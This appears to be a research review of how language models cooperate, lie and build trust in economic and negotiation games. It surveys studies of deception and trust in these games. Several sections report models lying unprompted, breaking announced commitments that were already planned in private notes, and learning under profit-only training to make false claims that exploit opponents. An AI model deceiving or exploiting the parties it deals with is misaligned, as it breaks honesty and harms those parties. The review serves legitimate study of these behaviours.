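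The low counts at the top of the table are not strong evidence of honesty. A message that only wishes the other player luck can't count as a lie, and a weaker model may not notice that lying would help. Taylor and Bergen also checked whether models with higher scores on a mathematics benchmark adjusted their lying more to the situation. They found only one statistically significant correlation out of three, based on seven models, and call this weak evidence.

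"Unprompted" here means only that the prompt did not ask for deception. It did tell the model to earn as many points for itself as possible. Small changes in wording had large effects on how often the models lied. In a prisoner's dilemma, Claude Haiku lied in 9 of 144 trials when the options were called A and B, and in 61 when they were called "cooperate" and "defect". The same change cut Mixtral's lies from 19 to 5. In Matching Pennies, a reminder that lying is morally wrong cut GPT-4 Turbo's lies from 23 to none, but Llama 3 70B still lied 58 times.

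### Private plans and public promises

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied promises over ten rounds, but tested only large models: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, five agents each wrote a private plan, announced a move in turn and then chose their actual move. The researchers counted a commitment as broken if the actual move differed from the announcement, and called the break premeditated if the announcement also differed from the plan.

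How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. When all five agents were copies of the same model, the rates ranged as follows across six games:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken commitments | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

A broken promise can also benefit the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill. Ordering the expensive meal is better for each person, but everyone is worse off if all five order it. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke their word in more than 96 percent of cases. The GPT agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00 points each per round. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99. A test that counted only broken promises would score these two groups almost the same.

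Honest announcements did not guarantee cooperation. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they at first announced the cheap meal but mostly ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal and still ordering it.

In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90 percent of the breaks already appeared in the private plan. This figure partly reflects the test's design. Each agent was prompted to state separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The software also showed each agent its own plan again before the final move. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan is not direct evidence of how the model reached its decision.

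### Lying about a price

*PieArena* compares large and commercial models in negotiations adapted from business-school courses, using another language model to judge which claims were lies. Many models lied more when bargaining over price alone than when negotiating several issues. The lie rate rose from 6.4 percent with several issues to 46.8 percent with price alone for o4-mini-high, a commercial "mini" model, and from 23.3 to 50.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

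The paper's explanation is that price haggling relies on claims that are hard to verify, such as those about costs, urgency or offers from others. This is plausible, but the single-issue results come from one scenario and the multi-issue results from two others, so the scenarios may account for some of the difference.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide the best evidence on a small model in this kind of bargaining. They tested Qwen3.5-9B alongside Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Each model bargained with copies of itself for up to six rounds over cheap everyday goods such as rice, bread and soap. Depending on the game, both sides, only one side or neither side knew the other's limit.

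GPT-5.2 scored the honesty of the better-informed side on the scale above. Qwen averaged about 1.2, between misleading and withholding, and the large models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Outright lies were rare, according to the paper. GPT-5.2 also rated credulity from 0 to 4, where 2 means an agent weighs claims critically and 3 means it tends to believe them. Qwen's less-informed agents averaged about 2.6, near the top of the range for the five models. When neither side knew the other's limit, Qwen was the most trusting of the five.

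The better-informed side did not profit from knowing more. When only the seller knew both limits, the Qwen seller got 42 percent of the available gain. When only the buyer knew them, the buyer got about 35 percent. All four large models showed the same pattern, which is the opposite of what game theory predicts. The informed agents seem to have conceded too much to less-informed opponents who opened with ambitious offers. In *PieArena*, by contrast, models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share, although this correlation doesn't show that lying caused it.

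These honesty scores also depend on what the judge counts as a lie. In one game, a Qwen seller with a limit of $2.08 described an offer of $2.30 as "a bit tight". The judge gave the seller a 0, the score for an outright lie. Another judge might have called this an ordinary bluff and given it a 1.

### What training for profit changes

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to bargain. They rewarded the model only for its own share of the gain, with zero for no deal, so they never rewarded dishonesty itself. They used two training methods, first having the model play a buyer or a seller against an untrained copy of itself.

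The trained buyer lowered the price by about 45 percent of the gap between the two sides' limits, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. The trained seller raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the gap, depending on the method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the more aggressive method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points.

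Some of the drop in honesty scores may reflect greedier demands rather than more dishonesty. In one pair of games about a bag of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17. Two untrained agents exchanged polite generalities and settled on $5.84, and the judge gave each a 2 for honesty. After both sides had trained together, their opening messages were just as bland, but the seller asked for $7.00, they settled on $6.50, and the judge gave the seller a 0. The judge's input included the prices as well as the messages, so it may have scored an extreme demand as dishonest.

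Training in a game with simpler payoffs can also lead models to make false claims. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, designed a game in which two players divide ten coins. In each round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the software divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

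When the researchers trained models against copies of themselves, the agents told the truth about their hands but learned to ask for all ten coins. Each player therefore averaged 27.5 points per round, when they could have averaged 50 by always giving the coins to the player who valued them more.

The result was different when Qwen 2.5 7B trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model that stayed fixed. After about 50 steps, the small model began to exploit its opponent. In one type of exchange, both players knew that GPT-OSS had rock and the small model had scissors. The small model falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, so GPT-OSS should ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS accepted this, although it could have checked the rule. Training strengthens whatever wording earns more coins, so the result doesn't show that the small model recognised its claim as false.

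The researchers set GPT-OSS to a low level of reasoning, which may have made it easier to fool. They report similar exploitation of GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, but ran that training only once.

### Training a model to reciprocate

The same paper also tests a training method called Advantage Alignment, which produced play similar to tit-for-tat. Ordinary training uses only the model's own advantage, the amount by which a choice turned out better than expected. The new method adds a term for the other player's advantage. In simplified form, the value used for training is:

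> own advantage now + β × own recent advantages × other player's advantage now

β sets the weight of the added term, and older rounds count less. Suppose a generous move costs the model 1 point and gives the other player 3, and β is 0.5. If the model's recent advantages add up to +2, the move's value is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training makes it more likely. If they add up to −2, the value is −4, and the move becomes less likely. The model learns to help a partner only when recent rounds have gone well.

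Qwen 2.5 7B agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points per round when playing each other in the coin game. Against greedy agents, they scored 26.2 points to their opponents' 30.0. Agents trained only to maximise the two players' combined points scored 17.5 against greedy agents, who scored 50.6. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a fixed reciprocating one, the new agent learned to cooperate.

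This reciprocity depends on players seeing what happened. The software reveals both hands and both requests after every round, so a player can respond to a lie in the next one. The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another small model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text.

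## Do small models build trust over repeated investment rounds?

Piche and colleagues had to train a small model to reciprocate, and it is mostly unknown whether small models build trust with a partner without such training. The usual test is the trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. In the studies described here, only one small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, invested over several rounds, and the researchers measured how well it predicted its own transfers. Most of the other evidence comes from large or commercial models.

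### What selfish players would do

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the game in 1995 in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*. The trustor starts with an endowment *E* and sends an amount *s* to the trustee. The experimenter triples *s*, and the trustee returns an amount *r* between 0 and 3*s*.

> Trustor's earnings = *E* − *s* + *r*
>
> Trustee's earnings = 3*s* − *r*

In some versions the trustee also has an endowment, which adds the same amount to its earnings whatever happens.

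Suppose *E* is 10. If the trustor sends all 10 coins and the trustee returns half of the 30 it receives, both earn 15. If the trustor sends nothing, it earns 10 and the trustee earns nothing. Each coin sent adds two coins to the players' combined earnings, but the trustee decides who gets them.

In a single round, a purely selfish trustee returns nothing, because every coin it returns lowers its earnings by one. A trustor who expects this earns 10 − *s* from sending *s* coins, so its best choice is to send nothing. Both players end up worse off than if the trustor had sent everything and the trustee had split the proceeds.

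Repetition can give the trustee a reason to return coins because it now has future transfers to lose. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*. The trustor sends all 10 coins every round, which are tripled to 30, but stops for good if the trustee ever returns less than an agreed amount *r*. A trustee that returns *r* every round expects to earn (30 − *r*) / (1 − *p*) in total, while one that keeps everything gets 30 now and nothing later. The trustee therefore earns at least as much by honoring the agreement if *r* is no more than 30*p*.

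Returning half, or 15 coins, is worthwhile for a selfish trustee if the chance of another round is at least one-half. The trustor needs at least 10 coins back to break even, so no agreement of this kind can work if the chance is below one-third. If both players know which round is the last, cooperation fails in that round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier one, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

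People return more than selfish players would. Johnson and Mislin's 2011 meta-analysis, *Trust Games*, combined results from many experiments. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses it as the human baseline and gives an average return of 37.2 percent of the tripled amount, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. The trustor breaks even at 33.3 percent, so sending 10 coins brings back about 11.2 on average. Despite this small average gain, returns too low to break even are common. A model's low transfers may therefore reflect realistic expectations of how people play.

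### Five rounds with one betrayal

In this invented example, a program plays the trustee for five rounds and returns half of what it receives, except in round 4, when it returns nothing. The trustor gets 10 new coins each round.

| Round | Sent | Returned | Trustor earns | Trustee earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
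| 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** | **50** | **60** |

The trustor ends with 50 coins, the same as if it had never invested, so its total doesn't show whether it trusted its partner. It lost its gains because it had the most coins at stake in round 4, when the trustee cheated. Sending all 10 coins every round would have earned 60, even with the loss in that round.

The amounts sent are more informative, and an experimenter can use them to calculate three measures:

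- **Trust growth** is the average increase in the amount sent while the partner keeps repaying. Here the amount rises from 4 to 10 over three steps, or 2 coins per round.
- **Reaction to betrayal** is the change in the next round. The trustor goes from 10 coins to 2, a cut of 80 percent.
- **Repair** is how much of that cut the trustor reverses once the partner starts repaying again. If it sent 6 coins in round 7, it would have reversed half of the cut.

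Five rounds are too few to measure repair in this example. The trustor chooses its round 5 transfer before the trustee resumes paying, so repair can't start until round 6.

Even the drop in round 5 has more than one possible explanation, because a trustor that knows this is the last round might send less for that reason alone. To separate this effect from a reaction to cheating, the experimenter can run the same five rounds with a trustee that never cheats and compare the amounts sent in round 5.

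High transfers aren't always a sign of trust either. A version in which the trustee can't return anything, as in the dictator game, would show how much a model gives without expecting repayment. If a model sends 5 coins in both versions, its transfers aren't evidence of trust.

### A small model that predicts its own transfers

Mannekote and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and two larger models play the trustor as invented characters, so the transfers partly reflect acting.

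The researchers tested whether a model's beliefs about people match how it plays them. Before the game, they asked it how traits such as age or education affect trust. The model then played a single round as each of 50 characters. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare its predicted order of the groups by trust with their order by average amount sent. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The table shows the median correlation across nine traits.

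| Question before the game | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups trust others more? | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| The same question, with the rules of the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars will each group send? | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The small model's predictions were worst when the question was closest to the actual task, contrary to the paper's conclusion that asking about dollars gives the most accurate order. Its dollar estimates also overstated by 56 percentage points how much of the variation in transfers came from a character's openness to new experiences.

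These correlations are rough, however. US citizenship, for example, divides the characters into only two groups, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. For Llama 3.1 8B, it switched from 1 to −1 when the question was about dollars instead of trust.

When the researchers put the small model's own beliefs into the game prompt, the correlation between those beliefs and its transfers rose from 0.40 to 1.00. But when they supplied slightly altered beliefs, the transfers no longer matched the beliefs in the prompt (a correlation of −0.14). An experimenter therefore can't assume that a small model will play a trusting or suspicious character as instructed.

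The models played several rounds against programs that returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5, and predicted their own transfers up to six rounds ahead. The score was the average size of their prediction errors. If a model predicts it will send $5 in each of three rounds but sends $5, $4 and $2, its errors are $0, $1 and $3, which average about $1.33.

In most cases, the errors grew as the models predicted further ahead, but Llama 3.1 8B's errors stayed level or fell slightly against the partners that returned $3 and $5. This may mean that it behaved steadily, but a trustor that sends the same amount every round is easy to predict without having built any trust. The forecast errors don't show whether the small model sent more as the game went on, and its partners in these games gave it little reason to do so.

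Characters affect larger models too. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, gave agents profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's backgrounds and attitudes. In single-round games, agents with more education or a higher social class sent more. This held for both models compared, but the average amounts differed between them. An average from one model with one set of characters is therefore weak evidence of how much language models in general trust a partner.

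### How much models expect others to return

A trustor's decision depends partly on how much it expects to get back. Yan and colleagues estimated this expectation for 20 models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

At each step of the method, the model sees five past transactions and predicts what share of the money a new trustee will return. A program uses this prediction to generate five new transactions, which replace the earlier ones in the next step. Because each step includes only a little evidence, the predictions gradually move towards the model's prior expectation.

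Suppose an invented model expects a return of 37 percent and gives this belief the same weight as evidence about 25 coins. The five transactions cover 75 coins, of which the trustees returned 90 percent. The model's estimate is then:

> (25 × 0.37 + 75 × 0.90) / 100 = 0.77

The program generates new transactions with a return rate of about 77 percent, which lead to an estimate of about 67 percent. The next estimate is about 59 percent. After ten steps, the estimate is about 3 points above the original 37 percent, apart from random variation. Yan and colleagues ran 30 steps from nine starting points and repeated each run 30 times.

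GPT-4.1's estimates came closest to the human distribution. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 underestimated the returns people give. The estimates from Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B clustered around two values, so an average would misrepresent them. The paper shows the small models' results only in charts and draws no separate conclusion about them.

The prompt tells the model to imagine that it is a researcher studying other people's decisions, so its answer is a forecast. A model might expect high returns but still refuse to risk its own money. Yan and colleagues tested how expectations relate to behaviour by having GPT-4.1 play the trustee. Its estimated expectation predicted how much it returned with a typical error of 0.119, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human average did almost as well, with an error of 0.127, and a starting assumption that every return rate was equally likely gave 0.161.

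GPT-4.1's forecasts also depended on who was sending the money. The expected return ranged from 29.8 to 44.7 percent across descriptions of the sender, which included a doctor, an AI and several public figures. Since the trustor breaks even at 33.3 percent, changing the description could change the forecast from a loss to a profit.

Most of this effect came from how kind the sender seemed. GPT-4.1 expected trustees to return about 18 percent to a sender who was neither kind nor competent, 20 percent to one who was only competent, 35 percent to one who was only kind, and 45 percent to one who was both. A test that gives the players names or personalities may therefore measure stereotypes along with trust.

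### When partners change every round

When the same two players repeat a trust game, a trustor who was cheated can respond in the next round. If partners change every round, a cheat can move on to someone new unless other players hear about the cheating. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gossip can solve this problem.

Their main test uses a simpler game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give another agent a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, and each player alternates between giving and receiving. When gossip is allowed, the receiver publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read these messages and refuse to help anyone with a bad record.

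An agent that helps another pays *c* now and receives *b* in the next round. If money in the next round is worth a fraction γ of money today, helping is worthwhile when γ*b* is at least *c*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, γ must be at least 0.2. The researchers set it to 0.99, so protecting a good reputation can be worthwhile when there is gossip. Without gossip, a selfish donor has no reason to give.

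The table shows how often donors helped in the version with no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |

None of these is a small open-weight model, though GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and o4-mini belong to the small commercial tier. Each result comes from five runs, and some are very uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 60 percent, for example, has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

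GPT-4o mini gave in 36 percent of cases even when nobody else would find out and the receiver could never repay it, so some of its giving with gossip may also have been unconditional. The evidence that reputation changed behaviour is clearer for the models that gave nothing without gossip.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a repeated investment game with changing partners, and gossip again left the agents better off overall. But the prompt for that game told agents that public messages might affect how others treated them later, so the result doesn't show that the models would have worked out the link between present behaviour and future treatment themselves.

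The agents could also limit the damage from cheats. When the researchers added an agent that never gave, the others helped it less and less as bad reports accumulated. Most models also did better than a pair of cheats who praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Cooperation also depended on the wording of the messages, and fell sharply when the researchers replaced them with a 0 or 1 without saying which meant "good".

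The "endless" games were short. An agent's reputation score was the number of times it gave minus the number of times it refused, and agents that always gave ended with a score of 4. Each agent therefore had only four chances to give, which left little opportunity to observe a reputation recovering after a betrayal.

### Why asking a model whether it trusts its partner doesn't work

The easiest way to measure a model's trust is to ask it, but its answer may be a poor predictor of what it will do. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared stated and behavioural trust in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are all large or commercial models.

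The researchers first tried to build trust between two copies of a model. In some conditions, the copies had a friendly conversation or received one that the researchers had written. In others, the instructions told one copy that the other was, for example, a long-time collaborator. That copy then completed three kinds of test:

- **Stated trust.** It answered 18 questions adapted from a questionnaire for people in close relationships, such as whether it had found its partner dependable.
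- **Investment.** It decided how much to invest in 36 versions of the trust game and related games, with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000.
- **Persuasion.** It received an argument against its usual answer to a question, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its mind.

Before any attempt to build trust, the models invested an average of 58 to 79 percent of the $10 budget and 33 to 75 percent of the $100,000 budget. These decisions were single answers to a prompt, so the study didn't test whether investment grows over repeated rounds.

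The questionnaire and the investments don't seem to measure the same thing, because a method that raised one didn't usually raise the other. Buyl and colleagues compared the methods by how much they changed each score, averaged over the three models. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Stated trust | $10 budget | $1,000 budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.04 |
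| Faith in the partner | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.06 |
| Predictability | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.09 |

All nine correlations are negative, although most are close to zero. The strongest is between faith in the partner and investment from the $1,000 budget. For example, a conversation in which the partner used humour raised stated faith by 12 percentage points but lowered that investment by 10 points.

Given these correlations, an experimenter can't use a rise in stated trust as evidence that a model will take more risks with its partner. The correlations compare ways of building trust, so they don't mean that the model with the highest stated trust invests the least.

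Buyl and colleagues suggest that the models may say they trust a friendly partner because they tend to tell others what they want to hear. Investment isn't a perfect measure of trust either, and it was slightly negatively correlated with openness to persuasion. All the methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. A developer who checked only the questionnaire or the investments could miss this weakness.

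Nobody has reported the same comparison for a small open-weight model. One reason to expect a similar problem is that Llama 3.1 8B's dollar predictions had no overall relation to the amounts it sent. But those predictions were about characters and didn't measure the model's trust in a partner.

### Knowing whom to trust and still failing to agree

An accurate judgement of a partner is useful only if the agent acts on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, from October 2026, separates judging from acting in the 20 linked negotiations mentioned earlier. Five parties try to agree on a project, and a deal needs four votes. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. Every negotiation has at least one deal that would satisfy the four honest parties, so they can always succeed without the saboteur.

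After each negotiation, every agent updates a score from 0 to 1 for each of the others. These scores are the only information that carries over to the next negotiation. The study compares three ways of producing them:

- **Counting evidence.** The agent counts good and bad actions, and a formula turns the counts into a score. In simplified form, the score is (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2), so six good actions and one bad one give 0.78. Older evidence counts less.
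- **Using a checklist.** The agent scores the others on five kinds of behaviour, such as how often they cast a deciding vote against a deal.
- **Free judgement.** The agent chooses its own criteria.

With the checklist and free judgement, the new trust score is 70 percent of the old one plus 30 percent of the latest assessment. An agent that starts at 0.5 and receives two assessments of 0.1 falls to 0.38, then to about 0.30. Trust therefore takes several negotiations to build or lose, as in a repeated trust game.

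The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the setting with two demanding honest parties, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 percent of assessments by the fifth negotiation. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate for either model.

To find out why, the researchers gave Grok agents the scores that earlier agents had formed, this time with advice on how to use them. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement in the setting with one demanding honest party.

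| How agents formed the scores | Scores without advice | The same scores with advice | New scores formed and used with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting evidence | 35.5 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Checklist | 37.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| Free judgement | 45.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |

Without any trust scores, the Grok agents agreed in 45.5 percent of negotiations. Advice raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points without changing the scores. The paper uses the term "trust-agreement gap" for the value in the scores that agents don't use without advice. The gap's exact size is unknown because better advice might raise agreement further.

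The advice needed accurate scores to work well. When every score was 0.5, agents with the same advice agreed in 49 percent of negotiations. With random scores they agreed in 55.5 percent, which wasn't clearly different from having no scores.

The agents' written reasoning suggests why accurate scores weren't enough. One agent trusted the party making an offer but rejected a deal worth 77 points because it hoped for one worth 92. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail, although four votes were enough to pass it. With advice, the demanding parties rejected fewer of the deals that met their minimum.

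The gap was clear only for Grok in this setting. With two demanding honest parties, the same comparison gave gains of 3.5 to 8 points, none clearly above zero. The advice made no detectable difference for Gemini, which may already have been using its scores as well as it could, or may have needed different advice.

The study included GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, but no small open-weight model. With reasoning off and no trust scores, GPT-5.4-mini agreed in 99.5 percent of negotiations. Its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its minimum, was 67.8 percent. Because the model accepted almost any offer, trust scores could hardly raise its agreement rate.

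## Are smaller models less cooperative than larger ones?

Most of the evidence on trust comes from large models, and it applies to small ones only if size makes little difference to cooperation. Some researchers claim that small models fail to sustain cooperation because they can't work out the consequences of their moves, but others claim that better reasoning makes models more selfish. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two findings from 2025 for the second claim. Li and Shirado observed that models optimised for reasoning cooperate less, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models take from shared projects without contributing.

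Smaller models are less cooperative than larger ones in some games and more cooperative in others. A model's developer and training often affect cooperation more than its size does, and hardly any study has varied size alone.

### How the same confusion looks in two games

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player always defects. A model that doesn't understand the rules and picks at random cooperates half the time, so it looks more cooperative than a selfish model that does understand them.

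In a shared-resource game, a confused agent looks like a greedy one. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish never recover. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month, which gives each of them 120 tons in a year. If each tries to take 12 tons a month, the lake is empty in the third month and each ends up with only 32 tons.

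A few errors are enough to ruin this game. The five agents make 60 choices in a year. If each choice has a 2 percent chance of being an overcatch that empties the lake, and is otherwise sustainable, the lake has only a 30 percent chance of surviving the year.

### The fishing game and its replications

Piatti and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim from the fishing game and two variants of it, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. Each group consisted of copies of one model. The table shows some of their 2024 results, with 15 runs per model.

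| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |

Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the largest and most powerful models reach a sustainable outcome. But size alone doesn't explain their results, since Llama 3 70B did as badly as the 8B version.

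The survival rate also doesn't show how individual agents behaved. Only 20 percent of Llama 3 8B's choices exceeded the sustainable amount, compared with 27 percent for GPT-4, which survived much longer. One choice in five works out to one agent in each group of five, so a single agent's overcatch may have been enough to ruin the other four.

The researchers attribute the smaller models' poorer cooperation to a lack of competence. They gave the models separate tests of 150 problems each, and the models that could calculate a sustainable catch by predicting what others would take also made the resource last longer. This is only a correlation, and a generally better model would probably do well on both.

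Piatti and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, telling it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody did that?" The added sentence lengthened survival by an average of four months, but it also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to work out.

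Three studies have since rerun GovSim, and the two from 2025 mostly upheld the claim about size. Curvo and Dragomir (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also reproduced the original pattern. They tested Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's answers) as well. Models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size, but needed more computation.

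The third replication contradicted the claim that only the largest models succeed. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, report that recent small models reached a sustainable outcome, particularly the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They confirmed that universalization helps, but attributed most of the benefit to the number included in the prompt. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. This supports the competence explanation, because a model that took too much out of greed would have little reason to stop when it learned the exact limit.

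### When better reasoning leads to defection

In GovSim, better reasoning helped models cooperate because restraint benefits them in the long run. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, better reasoning leads models to defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on that game and three others, and told each model to maximise its own points. The smallest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters, which is too many to count as small here.

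The five newer models nearly always defected, including the two that did not use a reasoning mode. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It sometimes identified its best move and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation isn't good evidence that it was kinder. The other models followed their instructions, so their defections don't show how they would behave with a different goal.

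The researchers then changed the rules so that even selfish players could benefit from cooperating. In one version, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round, which was enough to make cooperation worthwhile against a partner that punishes defection. In other versions, players saw their partner's record with others, let a mediator choose for them, or signed contracts that attached payments to certain moves.

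The table shows average earnings over the four games. A player scores 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average of six models | Qwen3 30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repeated rounds | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Partner's record | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Stronger models usually did better once cooperation was rewarded, but Qwen earned the most of the six models when players could see their partner's record. Some of the margins of error are wide, and each combination of models and rules ran only three times. Still, the same models defected in single rounds and often cooperated under the new rules, so they seem to have defected largely in response to the payoffs.

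*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* includes two small models in a game where players must pay into a shared project for some time before it yields anything. Qwen 2.5 7B tended to let others pay, and the project stalled, while Llama 3 8B reached the profitable stage. The paper describes Qwen as the stronger reasoner and concludes that high intelligence does not guarantee cooperation.

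Comparing two models can't establish this, because they come from different developers and differ in much more than reasoning. The comparison does show that models of nearly the same size can behave very differently. Messages promising specific amounts made cooperation higher and more stable, while vague slogans helped little, which fits the finding about numbers in GovSim.

### Developer and generation

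The widest comparison is Affonso's study of 25 mostly large or commercial models. The models played similarly in games of competition, coordination and strategic reasoning. For example, the standard deviation of coordination scores was 6 percent of their mean. In cooperation games, however, the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer accounted for more of this variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

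Each developer's cheaper models usually cooperated less than its more expensive ones. The two Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time, compared with 69 to 72 percent for the four larger Claude models. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 15 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 Mini 39 percent. Size may contribute to these gaps, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, and training may also differ between tiers.

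Changes between generations were just as large. OpenAI's "mini" models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 39 percent with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent with GPT-5 Mini, while Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent with Gemini 3. Comparing a small model from one year with a large model from another could therefore show a positive or negative effect of size.

Affonso's figures imply that defection rises from about 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 94 percent with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. He warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

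### Separating inability from unwillingness

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether models that fail to cooperate are unable or unwilling to. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, play office workers for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces.

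On its turn, an agent can ask others for information, answer their requests and submit finished tasks. A public list shows which agent has which information. Sending information is free and the sender keeps its copy, so an agent loses nothing by helping. Each agent's prompt includes the instruction to maximise the revenue of the whole group. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished tasks immediately completes about 204 tasks.

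A low score could mean that agents failed to ask, refused to answer or forgot to submit. The researchers therefore automated one side of the exchange at a time:

- **Automated requests.** The software asks for every missing piece. The agents decide whether to answer, so a low score is meant to indicate unwillingness.
- **Automated answers.** The software answers every request truthfully. The agents decide what to ask for and when to submit, so a low score indicates a lack of competence.

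The table shows the number of completed tasks as a percentage of what the simple program achieved, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Nothing automated | Automated requests | Automated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
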